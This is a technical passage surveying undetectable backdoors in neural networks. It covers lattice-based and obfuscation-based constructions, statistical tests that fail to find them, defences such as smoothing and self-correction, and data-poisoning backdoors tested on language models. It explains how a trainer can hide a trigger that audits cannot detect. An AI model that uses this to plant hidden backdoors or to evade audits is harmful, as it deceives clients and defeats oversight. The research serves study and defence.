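In general, d can be about D^(1/c) for any constant c. By the theorem, the resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable if at least one of GapSVP and SIVP has no efficient quantum algorithm. This holds however large the constant c is, because an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in D also runs in time polynomial in d.

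For a model of any actual size, though, the proof bases security on the hardness of lattice problems in d dimensions, not D. Existing software can solve these problems in 100 dimensions, so the proof gives no practical assurance in this example. Detecting the backdoor might still be hard without knowing which coordinates matter, but the proof does not establish that. With d = 1,000 and the same relation between d and D, the model would need a million input coordinates, and the key would have length 63.

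### Limits that the paper concedes

Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. It covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas training usually starts from random weights and then adjusts every layer.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other input. The client could also use the key to expose the trainer, by computing ⟨g, key⟩ for every g. The results are all close to half-integers in the backdoored model, whereas in an honest model they would be spread evenly between whole numbers.

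It is also unclear whether the backdoor would survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can protect any network against gradient descent, the standard training method, by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the output. In this network, a small change to a single weight never affects the output, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. But three identical copies would be obvious to anyone who looked at the weights, and there is no comparable result for the CLWE backdoor, which is sensitive to small changes in g. With a key of length 20, moving g by 0.0125 in the key's direction changes ⟨g, key⟩ by 0.25, so the key no longer reverses that cosine. Nobody has shown whether ordinary training would move the vectors in this way.

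### Is the key worth having?

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn raised a more serious objection, reported in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). They claim that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples in the CLWE construction than the key provides. The paper does not give their argument, but a short calculation supports the claim.

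With random Fourier features, the average similarity between the features of two inputs at distance r is exp(−2π²r²), on a scale where identical inputs have similarity 1. At distance 1 this is about 3·10⁻⁹. If an attacker moves an input by 1 in a random direction, each ⟨g, x⟩ changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. This is a whole cycle of the cosine, so the new phases are almost completely random. Averaged over all directions, the new score is about 3·10⁻⁹ times the old one, whatever the final weights are. If the squares of the final weights sum to 1, as Goldwasser and colleagues assume, individual scores are typically about 0.7 away from zero. Positive and negative scores should therefore be about equally common. A random step should then change the label about half the time, so an attacker who can query the model needs only a few attempts.

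The key is longer than 2 whenever d is greater than 1, and in the example its length is 20. Changing only a few coordinates is no advantage either, since the attacker can restrict the random step to 100 coordinates, change each by about 0.1, and get nearly the same result. Rescaling the inputs would not help the key holder, because it would rescale both the key and the random step.

Undetectability makes matters worse for the key holder, because random steps must work about equally well on backdoored and honest models. If they worked less well on backdoored models, trying them would be an efficient test for the backdoor.

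The trainer cannot safely choose a much shorter key. A shorter key means a smaller γ and more widely spaced pancakes. At length 0.5, the vectors g would have about 14% more variance in the secret direction than in any other, and the covariance attack could reveal that direction.

The objection doesn't affect the undetectability theorem, which only concerns whether the model can be distinguished from an honestly trained one. The key also still has some use, because it reverses the label of every input with a sufficiently clear score without querying the model, whereas a given random step works on only about half of those inputs.

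But the objection does weaken the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, which they say need changes of about √D. Course notes from MIT make a similar comparison for cryptographic backdoors in general. The √D comes from a theorem in high-dimensional geometry, by which a random input almost always lies within about that distance of a point with a different label. This is an upper limit, and the nearest such point can be much closer. With D = 10,000, the limit is about 100 and the key has length 20, but trying a few random steps of length 1 is usually enough to find one that changes the label.

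Goldwasser and colleagues also argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying that a classifier has no adversarial examples. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a backdoored version could look identical and yet have an adversarial example near every input. The signature construction is an example of this, at least for clients who can only query the model. If the original classifier is robust, only someone with the signing key can find a small change to an input that alters the backdoored version's output. Random Fourier features are not an example, because even honestly trained models of this kind aren't robust to changes as large as the backdoor key.

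### A backdoor with a provable advantage

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that does give its holder an ability outsiders lack. It works in networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix that never changes during training. The matrix turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m of outputs.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. If two vectors entering these layers are far apart, the final outputs must be far apart too, and the same holds for vectors that are close together.
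- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor produces a different kind of adversarial example from the one in the CLWE construction. The key holder can change any input and keep the output almost exactly the same. In the bank example, this key could not turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such pairs of original and changed inputs to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. They also propose a benign use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove who trained a model.

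To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses a key z whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of the matrix from a Gaussian, conditioned on the row's inner product with z being at most about √n/2^(n/m). Multiplying z by the matrix therefore gives almost zero, so the later layers receive nearly the same input for x and x + z.

If an outsider found two inputs whose outputs were anywhere near as close, subtracting one input from the other would give a nonzero vector of whole numbers that the matrix also sends almost to zero. Finding such a vector is hard if worst-case lattice problems are hard.

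Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength as the smallest difference between outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest that the key holder ever gets. The key is useful if this ratio is greater than 1. The CLWE backdoor's strength is less than 1, while the new backdoor's grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which is about 10³⁰ for n = 10,000 and m = 100. Other factors in the proof reduce this. For example, each layer of a common type of unit that multiplies negative values by 0.01 can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100.

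The new backdoor is also undetectable in a different sense. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, without any assumption about lattices, that no test can tell the models apart with an advantage greater than Õ(√(m/n)), even with unlimited time. In the example, √(m/n) is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires an advantage that is negligible in the cryptographic sense, and √(m/n) is not, so this backdoor does not satisfy it.

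Bogdanov and colleagues also found an efficient test that comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of the matrix's entries. In an honest matrix with n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The backdoor removes almost all variation in one direction from each of the 100 rows, which lowers the average by about 100. That is only 0.07 standard deviations, too little to detect in a single model. But a client with 2,000 independently backdoored models from the same trainer could average their totals, and the difference would be about three standard deviations of that average.

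In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing images, with n = 784 and m = 256. A simple classifier that used the network's output labelled about 89% of the test images correctly. At this size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little or no assurance that the backdoor is undetectable, and they left the exact distance to future work. In separate tests on single matrices with n up to 50, the LLL algorithm failed to find the key unless the inner products with z were extremely small. With n = 100, none of three other search methods came close to the key's strength of about 10⁹. But Bogdanov and colleagues reached that strength by making the inner products with z far smaller than the theorem allows, so a test with unlimited time could detect the backdoor. They consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but have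 not proved it.

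## Since 2022: what an audit of a model can and cannot establish

An auditor who receives a finished model wants a test that flags backdoored models and passes honestly trained ones. For models trained with random Fourier features, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that no efficient test can do this if CLWE is hard. An efficient test that flags 90% of backdoored models would then also flag very nearly 90% of honestly trained ones.

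The same reasoning limits robustness certificates. An efficient certifier that never wrongly certifies a model must reject every backdoored model, so it must also reject almost all honest models from the same training method, even if they are robust.

The theorem doesn't cover tests that take exponential time. It describes what happens as the dimension grows, so an efficient test might still work at any particular size. It also covers only the model, not the way people use it. Collins and colleagues point out that the key holder adds the same vector to every input, so a client who keeps a log of inputs might notice the repeated change.

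Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is broader than their proofs, which depend on the training method. The white-box proofs cover only two kinds of network with one hidden layer, and they require the trainer to control the random numbers used in training. The signature construction resists only tests that query the model. The "standard" assumptions also differ between constructions. The one for ReLU networks concerns the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, not short lattice vectors.

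Many backdoors are detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can find them. They still advise clients to assume that any classifier from an untrusted trainer may contain a backdoor. This advice is defensible because the client can't know whether the trainer chose a kind that tests can catch.

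### Six tests of a working backdoor

In September 2026 Collins and colleagues built the CLWE backdoor with ordinary numerical software and ran six statistical tests on it. Their main model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 features and a key that changed 10 coordinates. Two tests checked whether the entries of the random vectors followed a bell curve, and a third looked for directions with unusual variance. The other three compared backdoored and honest models on the distribution of their scores, the share of inputs with each label, and the pattern of their confidence. No test found a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two models were also about equally accurate, at 68.8% and 68.4%.

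They repeated one test of the vectors and one of the outputs for ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 input coordinates and keys of 5 to 40 coordinates. Again, neither test found a difference. They had expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the coordinates, but saw no such trend. The hardness theorem does not give a reason to expect this trend, because its guarantee gets stronger as the dimension of the secret grows.

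In Collins and colleagues' main model, the key changed the label of 87% of inputs. After they brought the inner products closer to half-integers, it changed at least 99.8%. A random vector used in place of the key changed 49%. They take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but the 49% also fits Christ and Gunn's objection to the value of the key.

Passing six tests is much weaker evidence than the proof, which covers every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of. These six were also unlikely to detect anything. A single coordinate of a pancake vector looks almost exactly Gaussian, and in the main model, the variance along the secret direction differs from the honest value by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰.

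Collins and colleagues also compared honest models with one another to check that the tests were sensitive enough, and again found no differences. This shows only that the tests rarely raise false alarms. Running them on a model with a flaw they ought to find, such as pancakes spaced widely enough for the covariance attack, would be a better check of their sensitivity.

The proof gives no assurance in so few dimensions. Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience and do not claim they are secure.

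### Random numbers the trainer does not control

The CLWE backdoor depends on the trainer's control of the random numbers, so one remedy is to take that control away. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove they are genuine, or that several servers could generate them together. In a joint protocol, each server first commits to a secret random string. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them, and the result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

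With random Fourier features, supplying the random numbers takes almost no work. The client can draw the vectors g and check that the finished model contains them unchanged. The trainer could still tamper with the final weights, so the client also needs a proof that the trainer computed them correctly. In a network where training adjusts every layer, the client can't recognise the original numbers in the finished model and needs a proof of the whole computation. Producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

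A more serious problem is that such a proof requires an agreed procedure to check against. This suits a client who knows exactly what to run and only rents the computers. But a client who hires a firm for its expertise lets the firm decide much of the procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that case to future work.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

A client who has only the finished model can still change how they use it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, in which the client adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the distance between two inputs is small compared with the noise, their averages are almost the same, whatever the trainer did to the model.

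Their theorem assumes that outputs lie between −1 and 1, that inputs are spread evenly over some region, and that the true function has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, moving an input by a distance r changes the smoothed output by at most e√2·r/σ, or about 3.84r/σ. Smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√D to the model's average error.

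With a key of length 20 and D = 10,000, the client needs σ of about 308 to keep the change in output below 1/4, and the bound on the added error is then about 61,500·L. That bound stays below 0.1 only if the true function changes by no more than 0.1 over a distance of 61,500. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, no two inputs are more than 100 apart, so such a function would be practically constant. A tighter calculation lowers σ to about 64 and the error bound to about 12,700·L, which is still far too large.

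The error bound is a worst case, and the limit on changes in output holds for any model, so a client can safely apply smoothing and then measure how much accuracy is left. For the random Fourier features in this example, almost no accuracy would be left. Noise with σ = 0.01 already moves the input a distance of about 1 in a random direction, which is enough to scramble the phases, so the smoothed output would be close to zero for nearly every input.

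A trainer who knows σ can also prepare for the noise. In the signature construction, for example, an error-correcting code can keep the backdoor working when noise corrupts part of the input.

Smoothing also does not make the averaged output correct. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a trainer who wants to harm one person can make the model wrong throughout the region around that person's input. Averaging over the region then gives the wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

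### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the model far from the input in question. They adapt an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction modulo 17 but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add 3 and 5, the user picks a random number, such as 11, and asks for 3 + 11, which is 14, and 5 − 11, which is 11 modulo 17. The user then asks for 14 + 11, which gives 8. This result is right if all three of the program's answers are correct. The user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result, without learning which questions the program gets wrong.

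Under a broad definition, a backdoor is any malicious choice among the models that are accurate enough on average. A defence is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever of these models the trainer supplies. The client can check average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but must take on trust that the true labels follow a suitably simple pattern.

One defence applies when the true values are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To estimate the value at a given input, it picks two random points on a line through that input, each of which, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The model is accurate at most such points, so the defence draws a straight line through the model's values at the two points and extends it to the input. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of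 queries does not depend on D, and the client needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear function takes at least about D of them.

The drawback is that this method loses accuracy. In many dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together compared with their distance from the input. Extending the line then magnifies any error in their values. The guarantee allows the error to grow by a factor of 20D. With D = 10,000, guaranteeing a final error below 0.1 would require the supplied model to be accurate to within 0.0000005 at most points. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a second version reduces the factor to roughly D^0.9 and prevents the trainer from biasing the average answer. A third version handles polynomials, but the factor already grows like D² for quadratic functions.

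Another defence produces a complete clean classifier for inputs made of random bits. It uses the correlation between the label and the parity of each set of bits (whether the set contains an odd or even number of 1s). The true labels must be close to a function for which each correlation is either zero or above a fixed threshold. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits have this property. The defence queries the supplied model to find which sets matter, then estimates their correlations from fresh labelled examples. It finds the same sets from any sufficiently accurate model, so the trainer cannot influence the result.

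This can save a lot of work, because researchers know of no polynomial-time method for learning such functions from random examples when the number of relevant bits grows slowly with D. But the theorem applies only if the supplied model is very accurate. For decision trees of depth 7 on 128 bits, the model can be wrong on at most one input in about 590,000.

No defence of this kind can work for all data. If the labels followed no pattern, the model's answers elsewhere would not help predict the label in question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that, without assumptions about the data, querying even an honestly trained model saves almost nothing over training a new one. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

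### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A client might also try to detect the attack as it happens. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker picks a function from a known class and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class. The two functions must give different outputs on the trigger, but they may differ on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which.

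The defender can train a fresh model on a small sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function, then check whether the two give the same output on the input in question. A small sample probably contains none of the altered points, so the fresh model tends to predict the original function's output. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable.

With unlimited computing time, the best defender fails with probability proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in a billion, the defender fails once in a million games, up to a constant factor.

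Efficient defenders can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, and some others. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence takes no longer than evaluating one tree. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

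The random trigger greatly restricts the attacker. Without it, the attacker could make the original and altered functions interchangeable, and no defender could win. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead assume that the attacker chooses the input but has no control over the data. The CLWE backdoor does not fit the game because the game draws its trigger from the same distribution as every other input, while adding the key can produce an input unlike any in the ordinary data.

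### Obfuscated models

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation alone would be enough. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues achieved both properties by changing what counts as honest training. In their setting, an honest firm trains a neural network by any method, then obfuscates it before release to protect trade secrets and training data. They proved that a dishonest firm can hide a backdoor in such a network if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

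A standard argument in cryptography shows how obfuscation can hide a backdoor. Adding a check that no input can pass leaves a program's function unchanged, so after obfuscation nobody can tell that the check is there. If the check compares a value computed from the input with a random number, a dishonest firm can replace that number with one that looks random but matches the value computed from a secret input. Outsiders can't detect the replacement, but the firm can now use the secret input to pass the check.

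This covers far more models than the CLWE construction, including deep networks, but only if the client accepts obfuscated models as normal. The theorem does not apply to a client who insists on receiving the network as it came out of training. Indistinguishability obfuscation is also impractical at present, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended provable undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) reported research on hidden capabilities that audits cannot reliably bring out.

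### Backdoors planted through labels

Many attacks on language models use poisoned training data instead. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a limit on these attacks. The attacker's rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor affects training only through the labels of the examples. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install, by poisoning, a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

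Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it triggered the backdoor if a secret weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, the sum was just the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models applied the rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained their own models on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%.

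In the hard version, all 16 weights were secret random numbers, and finding them is a problem closely related to LWE. Attackers and defenders both stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but couldn't apply the rule to new ones. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so this result reflects the limits of ordinary training on such rules rather than the hardness of lattice problems. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. Defenders again did about as well as attackers.

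The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, but a bank that suspects nothing has none. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to extract likely triggers from the backdoored model and labelled them by watching how the model responded. The rule required all of its secret strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

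Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to the CLWE and signature backdoors, because the trainer plants them through the random numbers or directly in the model. The theorem is therefore most useful to a client who runs the training and worries about poisoned data. A client who receives a finished model from a stranger can't tell whether the trainer influenced it only through the labels.
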